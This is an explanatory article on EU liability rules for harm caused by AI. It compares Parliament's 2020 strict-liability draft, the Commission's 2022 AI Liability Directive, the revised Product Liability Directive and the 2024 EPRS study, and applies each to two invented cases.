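# The European Parliament, Axel Voss and the EPRS Study on AI Liability

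## Liability for AI harm and the Commission's 2022 proposal

Civil liability law decides who must compensate a person for harm. In the European Union most of it is national, so a company whose AI system injures one person in France and another in Poland faces two sets of rules. Since 2020 the European Parliament has been the main EU institution pressing for common rules on harm from AI, and three texts have shaped the debate. In October 2020 Parliament adopted a draft regulation, which would have applied directly in every EU country. In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which each country would have had to write into its own law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A 2024 study for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), Parliament's research arm, proposed a regulation on liability for software in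 general. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, led Parliament's work on the 2022 directive.

### Fault, strict liability and proof

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the staff analysis behind the directive, uses a traffic accident to explain the existing law. The victim may have claims against the driver, the car's owner and the manufacturer. The claim against the driver is based on fault, so he pays only if he breached a duty of care and the breach caused the harm. In many countries the owner is strictly liable, which means she pays whether or not she was careless. The manufacturer is also strictly liable, but the victim has to show that the car was defective.

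The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a fault-based claim, the victim must normally prove the damage, the fault and the causal link between them. A rebuttable presumption makes this easier because once the victim has proved one fact, the court takes a second fact as true until the defendant disproves it. Reversing the burden of proof goes further, requiring the defendant to disprove fault from the start.

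AI makes fault and causation harder to prove because many companies contribute to one system, and often nobody can reconstruct why the system did what it did. In an example from the Commission's staff, a city cleaning robot fails to detect a colourful pushchair in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, hits the pushchair and injures the baby. The vision software may have been flawed, its supplier may have failed to send out an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The remote supervisor may have been inattentive, or an attacker may have jammed the sensors. An expert with access to the logs could perhaps show that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, and rule out jamming. But the route planner and the low-level controls also run on AI, so the expert might still be unable to tie the collision to one person's mistake.

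The example was hypothetical, as was most of the evidence. In 2022 the Commission's staff knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen. In a public consultation, however, 167 of 227 respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove claims involving opaque and complex AI. Among businesses, 35 of 85 agreed and 24 disagreed.

### How the EU makes a law

In almost every field, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament can ask for a proposal, as it did in 2020 when it requested strict liability for some AI systems, but it cannot compel one. Once the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, can amend it and must agree on a single text. They had equal say over the AI Liability Directive, according to the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, the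 official file on the proposal. Inside Parliament, one committee takes the lead and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads the negotiations. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) listed the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) as the lead committee and Voss as rapporteur.

### Two invented cases

Two invented cases make it easier to see what each text would do for a victim.

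**Case A.** A courier company runs a self-driving delivery robot bought from a manufacturer. The robot drives into two pedestrians. Each loses EUR 1.5 million in medical costs, care and earnings, for a total of EUR 3 million. At first nobody knows whether the cause was the robot's software or how the company used the robot.

**Case B.** An employer screens job applications with a hiring tool from a software company. The tool rejects a qualified applicant because she is a woman, and nobody at the employer looks at her application. She has lost the chance of a job and its salary and has suffered discrimination, but she has no physical injury.

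### The AI Liability Directive, step by step

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) proposed modest changes. Each country would have kept its own definition of fault, list of compensable damage and method of calculating compensation. The new rules would have covered only evidence in fault-based claims outside contract, for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Countries could have kept or added rules more favourable to claimants.

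Article 3 covered disclosure of evidence. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI safety, requires companies to document and log what their high-risk AI systems do (here and below, "high-risk" means systems that the AI Act classes as such), but it gives an injured person no right to see those records. Under the proposed directive, she would first have asked for the evidence from the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, or the user, the company that runs it. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing, by presenting enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could have ordered disclosure of only what was necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for trade secrets. Once she had sued, she would have had to try to get the evidence from the defendant before the court could order another company to disclose it.

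If a defendant in a claim for damages had defied such an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. In the cleaning-robot example, the victim wants the sensor data because she suspects that the sensors were dirty. If the company defied an order to disclose the data, the court would presume that they were dirty, though the company could still prove otherwise. Refusing the victim's earlier private request would not have led to this presumption.

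Article 4 contained the presumption of causality. It helps to picture the causal chain as two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and one from the output to the damage. The court would have presumed only the link from fault to output, and only under these conditions:

1. The claimant proves the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
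2. In the circumstances, it is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant proves that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The defendant could then have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

For high-risk systems, the Commission tied the first condition to the AI Act. Only certain breaches by a provider would have counted: poor training data, too little transparency, a design that prevents effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or failure to correct or recall a faulty system immediately. For a user, it would have been enough to prove that the company had ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data, and breaches of other legal duties could also have counted. The court would not have applied the presumption if the defendant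 showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped this exception would reward companies for keeping good records and handing them over.

Victims of other AI systems would have had no right to disclosure under Article 3, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for them to prove the causal link. It would have applied against private individuals only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

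The Commission later revised the text to match the final AI Act. The version that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2024 replaces "user" with "deployer" and lists a deployer's failure to monitor the system as a separate ground of fault.

Under the proposal, a provider that breached the AI Act by training its system on bad data would have been at fault, and the court could have presumed that the bad data led to the harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output harmed her, and how much she lost. Some breaches would not have triggered the presumption, such as the Commission's example of a provider that fails to file required documents with the authorities. That duty does not directly protect anyone from injury, and breaking it is unlikely to change what the system does. Running a system outside its permitted area would have triggered the presumption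 if the accident happened there. The breached duty also had to be meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, so a victim of discrimination could not have relied on a breach of a rule against physical injury.

### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The Commission's staff compared three options. The first only eased the burden of proof. The second also imposed strict liability on professional operators of a short list of risky systems, such as autonomous vehicles and drones, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, eased the burden of proof immediately and left strict liability to a later review.

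It gave several reasons. The systems that might justify strict liability because they can hurt bystanders were not yet widely on the market, so nobody could list them with confidence. The staff wrote that the proportionality of strict liability "cannot be affirmed with certainty at this point in time". National traditions differ widely, and insurers lacked the accident data to price the risk. Many businesses also objected. Of 84 business respondents, 59 opposed an EU minimum standard of strict liability that countries could exceed, but only 35 opposed a single fully harmonised regime. Among citizens, 68 of 88 favoured full harmonisation.

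The staff's cost estimates do little to support the delay. Easing the burden of proof would have saved a victim about EUR 2,000 in litigation costs per case, and adding strict liability would have raised that to about EUR 2,500. Liability insurance premiums across the EU would have risen by between EUR 5.35 million and EUR 16.1 million a year with eased proof alone, and by between EUR 8.89 million and EUR 26.82 million with strict liability but no new insurance duty. These increases are small for a market of that size. The estimates are rough, and the savings per case leave out people who would never have sued under the old rules. The argument for waiting therefore rested mainly on uncertainty about the technology. The 2024 EPRS study later criticised the assessment.

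Article 5 set the review for seven years after the directive entered into force. Countries would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the review was due five years after that deadline. In the meantime the Commission would have collected data on incidents. It would then have examined whether operators of certain AI systems should face strict liability and whether they needed insurance, and attached a new proposal only "where appropriate".

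### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive together with a revised Product Liability Directive, and only the second became law. The revised directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive under which it was doubtful whether software counted as a product. The new directive counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

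A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may remove that defence in some circumstances.

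Under the European Union's product liability directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. The preamble to the text prepared for signature, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury or damage to property, such as a salary never earned.

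The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive remains in force only for products placed on the market before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

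### What the victims could recover

Suppose that the robot in case A is high-risk, as the Commission's staff assumed for the cleaning robot, and that the courier sent it out at night although its instructions forbid use after dark. Under the AI Liability Directive, the pedestrians could have obtained the logs, proved the breach and relied on the presumption that darkness caused the robot to fail to detect them. The collision would have proved that this failure caused their harm. The courier would then have owed each of them compensation under national law, up to the full EUR 1.5 million. But if the courier had followed every instruction and taken all reasonable care, the directive would not have helped them recover anything from the courier.

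Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the pedestrians can also sue the manufacturer, without having to prove carelessness. A robot driving into pedestrians in ordinary use looks very much like an obvious malfunction, and injury is the typical result. If the manufacturer cannot rebut the presumptions, it owes the pedestrians their full material losses of EUR 3 million, since the directive sets no ceiling. These rules apply only if the robot reached the market on or after 9 December 2026. For an older robot, the pedestrians can still sue under the 1985 rules, but without the new presumptions. If the robot was not defective and the courier was not at fault, neither directive makes anyone pay, and the pedestrians depend on whatever strict liability their own country provides.

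The applicant in case B can get compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive only if the rejection causes her a medically recognised psychological illness and she can show that the tool was defective. The AI Liability Directive would have let her seek disclosure from the employer and the software company, because hiring tools are on the AI Act's high-risk list. If the records showed that the company had trained the tool on data that failed the AI Act's quality criteria, the court could have presumed that the data led to her rejection. She would still have needed a national law that compensates discrimination, and she would have had to prove what she lost by being rejected, which is difficult if forty other people also applied.

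Her claim would also have depended on how the employer used the tool. The Commission excluded damage from human decisions in which the AI system only gave advice, reasoning that the victim could then trace the harm to a person as in cases without AI. If a recruiter had read the tool's low score and rejected her himself, the directive would not have helped her, even if he followed the score every time. Equal-treatment law would still have given her a claim against the employer, as it does now.

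## The 2020 resolution on strict liability for high-risk AI

In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and included a complete draft of 15 articles, two years before the Commission made its proposal. Voss wrote the resolution as rapporteur for JURI. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote.

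Parliament saw no need to rewrite liability law as a whole, because product liability already covered the producers of defective systems and national fault-based law covered most cases involving hackers. The gap was in the rules for whoever runs the system. A person hit by a robot in the street has no contract with the company running it, and under a fault-based rule she has to prove that the company was careless.

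### Why the operator pays

Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car ("a car or pet" in Voss's draft), who controls a risk to other people. The analogy works even if the operator does not know why the system failed, since a car owner under strict liability pays without knowing why the brakes failed. The operator is also often the first party that a victim can identify. Operators did not have to be businesses, so the private owner of a self-driving car could have been one.

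The draft regulation covers two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, like the courier company in case A, benefits from running the system and has some control over the risk. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. In case A, this could be a software firm that updates the robot's maps and navigation every night.

In *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, Voss (2020) made only the frontend operator liable and wanted backend operators to fall under the same rules as producers. Parliament made backend operators liable too because they may control more of the risk than the frontend operator. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a later study for JURI, Bertolini (2025) took up the operator concept but preferred to make a single operator liable.

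The definition of a backend operator may have a gap. *AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary published by the AI-Regulation Chair, an academic research group, gives the example of a firm that designs a system and keeps it running but buys the data from a broker. The commentary points out that such a firm might not count as a backend operator if it has to meet every criterion.

The boundary with product liability is also awkward. A backend operator that counts as a producer is liable under the Product Liability Directive, which requires the victim to prove a defect. If the frontend operator is also the producer, the proposed regulation takes precedence. Parliament separately asked the Commission to widen the definition of "producer" to include backend operators. If the Commission had granted both requests in full, backend operators would have come under product liability, and the regulation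 would have applied almost entirely to frontend operators.

### Strict liability for systems on a list

The resolution defines a high-risk system as one on the regulation's own list, which is unrelated to the AI Act's. To be listed, a system must operate autonomously and have a significant potential to harm people at random, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Parliament had in mind people in a public square or a neighbouring house, rather than a patient who has agreed to surgery.

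The adopted text does not list the high-risk systems. Its annex contains only an ellipsis in square brackets, which left the choice to the Commission. Voss had named five types in his draft: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. In *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), a press release from his political group, the EPP Group, he gave self-driving cars and parcel delivery drones as examples. A pavement delivery robot would probably have qualified as high-risk under his draft, but he put robots in a sector called "assistance", so a courier could have disputed the classification.

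For a system on the list, the victim would have had to prove the harm and that the system caused it. The operator could not have escaped liability by showing that it took every precaution or that the system acted autonomously. The only defence in Article 4 was force majeure, an extraordinary event outside the operator's control. Under Article 10, however, a victim who contributed to the accident would have received less, and one who was solely to blame would have received nothing.

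The operator would have owed up to EUR 2 million for death or injury, and up to EUR 1 million for damage to property or for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Compensation for an injured person would have covered medical costs, lost earnings and the cost of increased needs. If the victim died, the operator would also have paid for the funeral and supported the victim's dependants.

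Victims would have had 30 years from the date of the harm to claim for death or injury. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit would have been 10 years from the damage or loss, or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ended first.

Frontend operators would have had to insure the system's operation, and backend operators their services, for the amounts in the proposed regulation. An operator already covered under another compulsory insurance scheme, such as motor insurance, would not have needed a second policy if the existing one covered the same risks and amounts.

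### Presumed fault for everything else

Liability for all other AI systems would have remained fault-based, but the court would have presumed the operator's fault. Under Article 8, the operator could avoid liability by showing that the system had been activated without its knowledge, although it had taken all reasonable measures to prevent this. It could also avoid liability by showing that it had chosen a suitable system for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates.

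The preamble makes the second route easier than it looks. If an operator bought a certified system, the court would have presumed that it chose carefully. The court would also have presumed careful operation if the operator could prove that it monitored the system regularly and reported possible irregularities to the manufacturer, and careful maintenance if it installed every update. A well-organised courier could therefore have prepared its defence in advance by keeping good records.

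The operator's liability would have gone beyond ordinary fault in one case. If a hacker modified the system and then disappeared or had no money, the operator would have had to pay in the hacker's place. National law would have set the amount of compensation and the time limits for all these claims, so the EUR 2 million cap would not have applied.

### Case A: two pedestrians and one cap

If the delivery robot is on the list, the courier is strictly liable. But the two pedestrians' claims total EUR 3 million, and Article 5(2) requires the court to reduce claims from the same operation proportionally until they fit under the cap of EUR 2 million. Each pedestrian therefore gets EUR 1 million, two thirds of her claim.

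The drafting leaves some doubt about this result. Voss's version capped the total at EUR 10 million for everyone injured in one operation, so both pedestrians would have recovered in full. Parliament reduced the figure and reworded the cap to refer to "an affected person", but kept Article 5(2), the paragraph on sharing. The preamble also describes the cap as applying to the harm of a single person. A court could have relied on that to allow EUR 2 million for each pedestrian, which would have covered both claims. The shared cap is the more natural reading, however, because a separate cap for each person would have left Article 5(2) with almost no effect.

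If the software firm that updates the robot's navigation is a backend operator but not a producer, it and the courier are jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrians can demand the whole EUR 2 million from either of them. If the courier pays them in full, it can recover part of the money from the software firm according to how much control each had over the risk. A firm with 70% of the control would owe the courier EUR 1.4 million, but if the firm is bankrupt, the courier bears the loss. Voss's draft would have divided the compensation equally between liable deployers by default.

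Each pedestrian is still EUR 500,000 short. If the robot was defective, they can sue its manufacturer for the rest under product liability law. It is less clear whether they could also sue a careless courier under national fault-based law. Article 2 preserves several kinds of additional claim against an operator, including those based on contract, product liability and anti-discrimination law, but does not mention ordinary negligence.

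### Case B: a rejection with no verifiable loss

The blank list makes it uncertain which rules would have applied to the hiring tool. The preamble mentions biased recruitment decisions among the severe harms AI could cause. But the definition of high risk focuses on random harm to strangers, and none of Voss's five types resembles recruitment software. If the tool had stayed off the list, the court would have presumed that the employer was at fault. An employer that never looked at the applications would have struggled to show that it monitored the tool.

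The applicant's main difficulty would have been proving her loss, because discrimination alone was not enough under the draft regulation. She would have had to show considerable detriment, a demonstrable impairment of her personal interests and a verifiable economic loss. A court could calculate that loss from average past revenues, for example, but this method suits a shopkeeper whose sales collapse better than someone who was never hired. If the employer's records showed that she would otherwise have been hired, she could have cited the salary as her loss. Without such records, she would probably have had to rely on existing equal-treatment law, which the draft left in place.

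The draft regulation would have been better for her than the 2022 directive in one respect. It had no exception for AI systems that only advise a human, so a recruiter's approval of the tool's rejection would not automatically have ended her claim. Voss's own draft would have given her nothing, because it excluded immaterial harm, which he argued anti-discrimination law dealt with better.

### Objections to the design

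The caps drew the sharpest criticism. *AI and Civil Liability* objects that they contradict the principle of full compensation and can leave victims of a dangerous system worse off than victims of an ordinary one. Case A supports the second objection. If the robot is on the list, each pedestrian gets EUR 1 million. If it is not, and the courier cannot prove that it was careful, each gets the full EUR 1.5 million in a country that compensates such losses in full. The commentary also doubts that the regulation would have covered purely moral damage, such as distress without physical injury.

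Parliament answered that product liability can involve a whole product line with the same defect, whereas the regulation concerns one person harmed in one operation, so its ceiling should be much lower. This explains why the total liability should differ, but not why one badly injured person should receive only part of her losses. Parliament even promised victims "full compensation" in the preamble. For accidents with losses far above the caps, it suggested that countries set up temporary compensation funds.

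Listing high-risk systems lets a company check whether it needs insurance, but new systems may injure people before anyone adds them to the list. Parliament wanted the Commission to review the list at least every six months and to start assessing a new system at the same time as the product safety checks. An amendment would have taken effect six months after adoption, so a system that missed one review could have stayed off the list for about a year.

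For this period, Parliament proposed in the resolution itself that, as an exception, an unlisted system that caused repeated incidents with serious harm should fall under strict liability, and that a later listing should apply retroactively from the first such incident. The draft articles included none of this. *AI and Civil Liability* observes that it is also unclear who would decide, or whether two incidents count as "repeated". An operator could have found out only after an accident that it should have had insurance.

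The overlap with product liability causes the most trouble when one company both builds and runs its vehicles. In that case, Article 11 gives the regulation precedence over the Product Liability Directive, which suggests that the EUR 2 million cap applies. However, Article 2 preserves product liability claims against operators. Because a great deal of money would have been at stake, a robotaxi company would have argued that the cap applied, while its victims would have argued that they could still claim under product liability law.

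Victims of unlisted systems would still have had trouble proving their claims, because a presumption of fault does not establish that the AI system caused the harm. Article 8 required the producer to give information to both the victim and the operator, whereas Voss's draft had required this only for the operator. Victims could also have used data generated by the system, but the same commentary notes that a layperson needs an expert to interpret such data. The draft also set no specific penalty for a producer that refused to cooperate.

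Insurance would have been the main cost for small firms. Voss trusted insurers to develop suitable policies, but Parliament was less confident and warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market could lead to disproportionately high premiums. It asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover, but rejected a publicly funded EU scheme and gave small operators no exemption.

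The European Commission's staff later agreed that premiums would probably exceed the real risk at first. They also expected small firms to benefit, since insurance replaces an unpredictable and possibly ruinous claim with an annual premium. The study behind this assessment had a low response rate, so it is weak evidence of what small firms would have paid.

### What the Commission took up in 2022

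The European Commission's staff compared their plans with the resolution point by point. They agreed with Parliament that liability law needed only specific adjustments and that victims needed help with proof in fault-based claims. They also considered Parliament's model of strict liability with compulsory insurance for a list of risky systems. Under that model, the Commission could have amended the list by itself unless Parliament or the Council objected. The Commission postponed the strict liability model but acted on Parliament's request to modernise product liability.

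The Commission left out most of Parliament's text, although the staff called their approach to proof "slightly more targeted". It did not adopt the general presumption of fault, which the staff considered broader than the specific problems of AI required. It also dropped the standard of care in Article 8, the rules on recourse between operators, the time limits and the caps. However, its rules on proof could have helped a victim against anyone liable under national fault-based law, whereas Parliament's draft covered only operators.

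They preferred a directive to a regulation partly because they expected governments to struggle to agree on directly applicable rules. The pedestrians in case A would have done better under Parliament's draft if the robot was on the high-risk list and the courier had done everything right. If the courier had been careless, the pedestrians would have done better under the Commission's directive, because it did not cap compensation.

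## The 2024 EPRS study and its software liability regulation

Parliament and the Council did little with the AI Liability Directive until they had finished the AI Act in 2024. By then the revised Product Liability Directive was almost law, and several governments and MEPs doubted that the EU needed a second liability law. JURI asked for a complementary impact assessment, in which Parliament's researchers or outside experts re-examine parts of the Commission's assessment. The EPRS published it on 19 September 2024 as *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, written by Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany. The study was advisory, so JURI did not have to follow it.

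Hacker concluded that the directive was still necessary. As the law firm Noerr (2024) explains, he found that product liability does not adequately cover discrimination, violations of personality or intellectual property rights, or purely financial loss. But he wanted to change so much of the directive that little more than its basic method would have survived.

### What the Commission left out

Hacker criticised the Commission for leaving out policy options and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, above all those of strict liability. *Tackling AI liability*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, lists the missing options: a regulation, strict liability combined with caps on compensation, a wider range of presumptions of negligence, and a full reversal of the burden of proof that the defendant could rebut.

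The Commission's staff had at least estimated insurance premiums and considered a general presumption of fault, but the lack of liability caps is a more serious omission. A cap limits how much an insurer can lose on one accident, so an estimate without one may make strict liability look more expensive than it has to be.

### One regulation for all software

Hacker's most ambitious proposal was to turn the directive into a software liability regulation. He expected that national versions of a directive would differ and that this would hurt both developers and consumers. According to *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive into a Software Liability Regulation*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, he also noted that the EU had recently moved from directives to regulations in product safety, and suggested doing the same for product liability.

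Hacker had been arguing for a single regulation since the Commission published its proposals. He called for one in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), but admitted that most governments cherish their own liability law and were unlikely to agree. They were still unlikely to agree in 2024. Linklaters counted the switch from a directive to a regulation among his most controversial ideas, and within weeks the EU adopted the revised product liability rules as a directive. A regulation would also harmonise only the rules it contains. If each country kept its own definitions of fault and compensable damage, the same rules of evidence could still lead to different awards in France and Poland.

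Hacker wanted to include software without AI because it can cause the same problems of proof. Modern programs are complex enough that an outsider may be unable to show who made a mistake or what harm it caused. A wider law would also match the scope of product liability and avoid disputes over whether a program counts as AI. In his earlier paper, Hacker warned that some companies advertise ordinary software as AI, which could lead a victim to sue under the wrong law.

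Suppose a programmer wrote a rule into the hiring tool in case B that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. The rule could exclude many women who stayed at home with small children. The AI Liability Directive would probably not have applied, since the AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Under a software liability regulation, the applicant could have asked for the evidence.

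The presumption of causality is difficult to extend to ordinary software. Hacker proposed the same condition for such software as for AI systems outside the high-risk category, so the court would have to find it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, a commentary on the study, points out that courts would judge this difficulty by features such as autonomy and opacity, which ordinary software may not have. Courts could perhaps borrow from product liability law. The preamble to the Commission's 2022 proposal on defective products listed factors for courts to consider, including the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the causal link. These could also apply to a banking program with millions of lines of code, but Hacker's regulation would have needed to specify them.

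MediaLaws also warns that the rule could discourage innovation, because developers of ordinary software have no list of duties to follow like the one in the AI Act. This objection is weaker, because the claimant would still have had to prove a fault before the court presumed anything about its effects, and careless software developers can already be liable under national law.

### Beyond the high-risk list

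For AI systems, Hacker proposed a "high-impact" category that would be wider than the AI Act's high-risk class. As LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes it, the category would have included:

- all high-risk systems;
- general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT;
- autonomous vehicles and other systems in transport, including aviation security, marine equipment and rail;
- insurance applications beyond health and life insurance.

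Hacker's reason was that the AI Act classifies systems by their risk to society and can overlook serious risks to individuals. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, yet most of the AI Act's duties do not apply to it directly, because the EU regulates vehicles separately.

Claimants could have demanded evidence about general-purpose AI. If the provider had breached the AI Act's safety duties for these models, such as evaluating them and mitigating systemic risks, the court would also have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. MediaLaws objects that a provider cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that without a clear code of practice, which was still in draft at the time, nobody could say how much mitigation was enough.

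The 2024 proposal went further than Hacker's earlier paper, since it would have exposed providers of general-purpose models to disclosure orders even over low-risk uses. There he had argued that such a model should fall under high-risk liability only when someone puts it to a high-risk use. He warned that if only one of a model's 1,000 applications were high-risk, liability for all of them could be too expensive for the provider. That warning was partly about strict liability, however, which costs a provider far more than a duty to disclose evidence.

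The Commission's directive also had a gap for systems that the AI Act bans. It gave victims of high-risk systems a right to disclosure but did not mention prohibited ones, so the victim of an illegal system could have been worse off than the victim of a legal one. The AI Act punishes a breach of the ban only with fines. Hacker proposed either strict liability for these systems or presumptions of fault and causality that the defendant cannot rebut. Either way, the company would have to pay once the victim proved that the system harmed her. Evidence of careful design would be irrelevant, because even a flawless prohibited system should not be in use.

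### Mistakes after the output

Hacker's proposal on human oversight addresses a timing problem in the 2022 directive. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers to assign someone to do it. Often that person's job is to catch a bad output before it does harm. But under the directive, the court would have presumed only that the defendant's fault led to the output. A supervisor's failure to check an output that already exists cannot have caused it, so the presumption would not have helped people harmed by outputs the supervisor should have caught.

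Hacker therefore wanted courts to presume that a breach of the oversight duties caused the harm. In return, he would have let providers rebut the presumption of causality if they first broke the AI Act but later fixed the problem.

In both the study and his earlier paper, Hacker also argued that a developer should not be able to rebut the presumption by saying that every such system makes mistakes. In an example from the earlier paper, a bank's face recognition software mistakes a customer, Ms Smith, for a robber, after being trained on images of which only 25% showed women. The bank automatically freezes her accounts, she misses her payments, and she loses her home. The developer could reply that a system trained on balanced data might have misidentified her too. That is true of almost any machine learning system, so if courts accepted it as a rebuttal, the presumption would never help anyone.

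### Easier access to evidence

Hacker wanted to drop the directive's plausibility test for most claimants seeking disclosure. They would only have had to show that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. Inside Privacy mentions a slightly stricter variant, in which claimants would also have had to show it was "not implausible" that the AI caused the damage. The defendant would have had to present the evidence in a form that a consumer or her lawyer could understand.

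The argument for a low threshold comes from discrimination law, where claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. Hacker observed that even this requirement often overwhelms them. He also expected defendants to hand over large amounts of inconclusive data, which only an expensive expert could sort through. A duty to explain the evidence would reduce that cost, although the defendant would write the explanation.

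A low threshold could also help a company obtain a competitor's trade secrets, so Hacker kept the plausibility test for competitors. MediaLaws doubts that this is enough, since a claimant who is not a competitor today may become one later or pass the documents on. The site recommends strictly defining non-competitors and banning reuse of the information. The ban seems more useful because a court can enforce it whatever the claimant's business. Hacker's change would also have kept the directive's safeguards for trade secrets.

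### Who pays along the supply chain

An AI product may involve a model developer, a company that adapts the model, a manufacturer and a deployer. Hacker wanted them to be jointly liable, with EU rules on how the one that pays can recover money from the others. According to Inside Privacy, he offered three options: presume that every liable company bears an equal share, exempt small and medium-sized firms, or ban contract terms that restrict a downstream company's right to recover from its suppliers.

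Equal shares are simple but crude. If the courier, the manufacturer and a navigation software firm are all liable for the EUR 3 million in case A, each bears EUR 1 million, even if the software firm caused most of the problem. Parliament's 2020 draft would have divided the compensation by each operator's control over the risk, which is fairer but gives the companies more to dispute. The ban on contract terms addresses unequal bargaining power. Without it, a large model developer could insist on a clause limiting its liability to a year's subscription fees, and a small courier would have to accept it or find another supplier.

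The exemption for small firms is harder to defend because either the other companies or the victim must bear the exempt firm's share. In his earlier paper, Hacker preferred subsidised insurance, together with a milder regime for a small firm's first three years on the market. During that time the court would presume the firm's fault and the causal link, but the firm could rebut both presumptions. Insurance subsidies would at least spread the cost among taxpayers.

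### How far Hacker went on strict liability

Agence Europe's news report on the study, *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, attributes that view to Parliament in its headline. The attribution is wrong because Parliament had not adopted the study, and the headline also overstates Hacker's recommendation. Except for prohibited systems, he recommended only a more detailed assessment of strict liability, possibly in preparation for a future regulation.

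Hacker listed arguments for and against strict liability. It makes compensation simpler, makes companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, and helps to enforce the rules. But it could deter companies, especially small ones, from developing or using AI, and encourage vexatious claims, particularly for immaterial harm. People may also miss benefits such as better medical diagnosis if useful systems never reach the market. MediaLaws criticizes Hacker for naming these competing interests without saying how to balance them.

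Hacker's earlier paper did propose a balance. He distinguished systems that should cause no harm when they work properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI, from systems that must disadvantage some people to work, such as credit scoring and hiring tools, which have to reject some applicants. For high-risk systems of the first kind, he wanted strict liability with a cap. For the second kind, he wanted courts to presume fault and causation but let the company show that the system worked properly and the rejection was justified. Otherwise, an employer would have to compensate every unqualified applicant it rejected.

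As a rough test, he suggested that a system belongs in the second group if a considerable share of its outputs, for example more than 20%, would harm someone even if every prediction were perfect. (The paper attaches this test to the first group, evidently by mistake.) The threshold can give inconsistent results. An employer that hires nine out of ten applicants would fall below it and face strict liability, while one that hires one in ten would not, even though both use the same tool. It would be simpler to ask whether the system's purpose is to choose between people.

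The paper also gave reasons for strict liability that the Commission's cost estimates barely address. A company liable only for carelessness has no reason to consider how much it uses a risky system, as long as it uses it carefully. Under strict liability, each additional robot on the street raises the company's expected costs, which gives it a reason to limit their number. Courts would also avoid the question of what a careful developer would have done, which is expensive to settle. Hacker argued that product liability, although officially strict, does not avoid this question, because a claimant alleging a design defect has to show much the same thing as one alleging a breach of duty.

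### The two cases under Hacker's proposals

In case A, the pedestrians could have obtained the robot's logs by showing that they were injured and that an AI system steered the robot. If the logs showed that the courier had assigned nobody to supervise the robot, and the robot was high-risk under the AI Act, the courier would have breached its duty of oversight. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the collision, and the courier would have owed the full EUR 3 million in a country that compensates such losses in full. The courier could have rebutted the presumption by proving that the robot moved too suddenly for any supervisor to stop it. But if the courier had done everything right, it would have owed the pedestrians nothing under Hacker's 2024 proposals, just as under the Commission's directive. It would have had to compensate them only under the strict liability that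 Hacker wanted the EU to study further.

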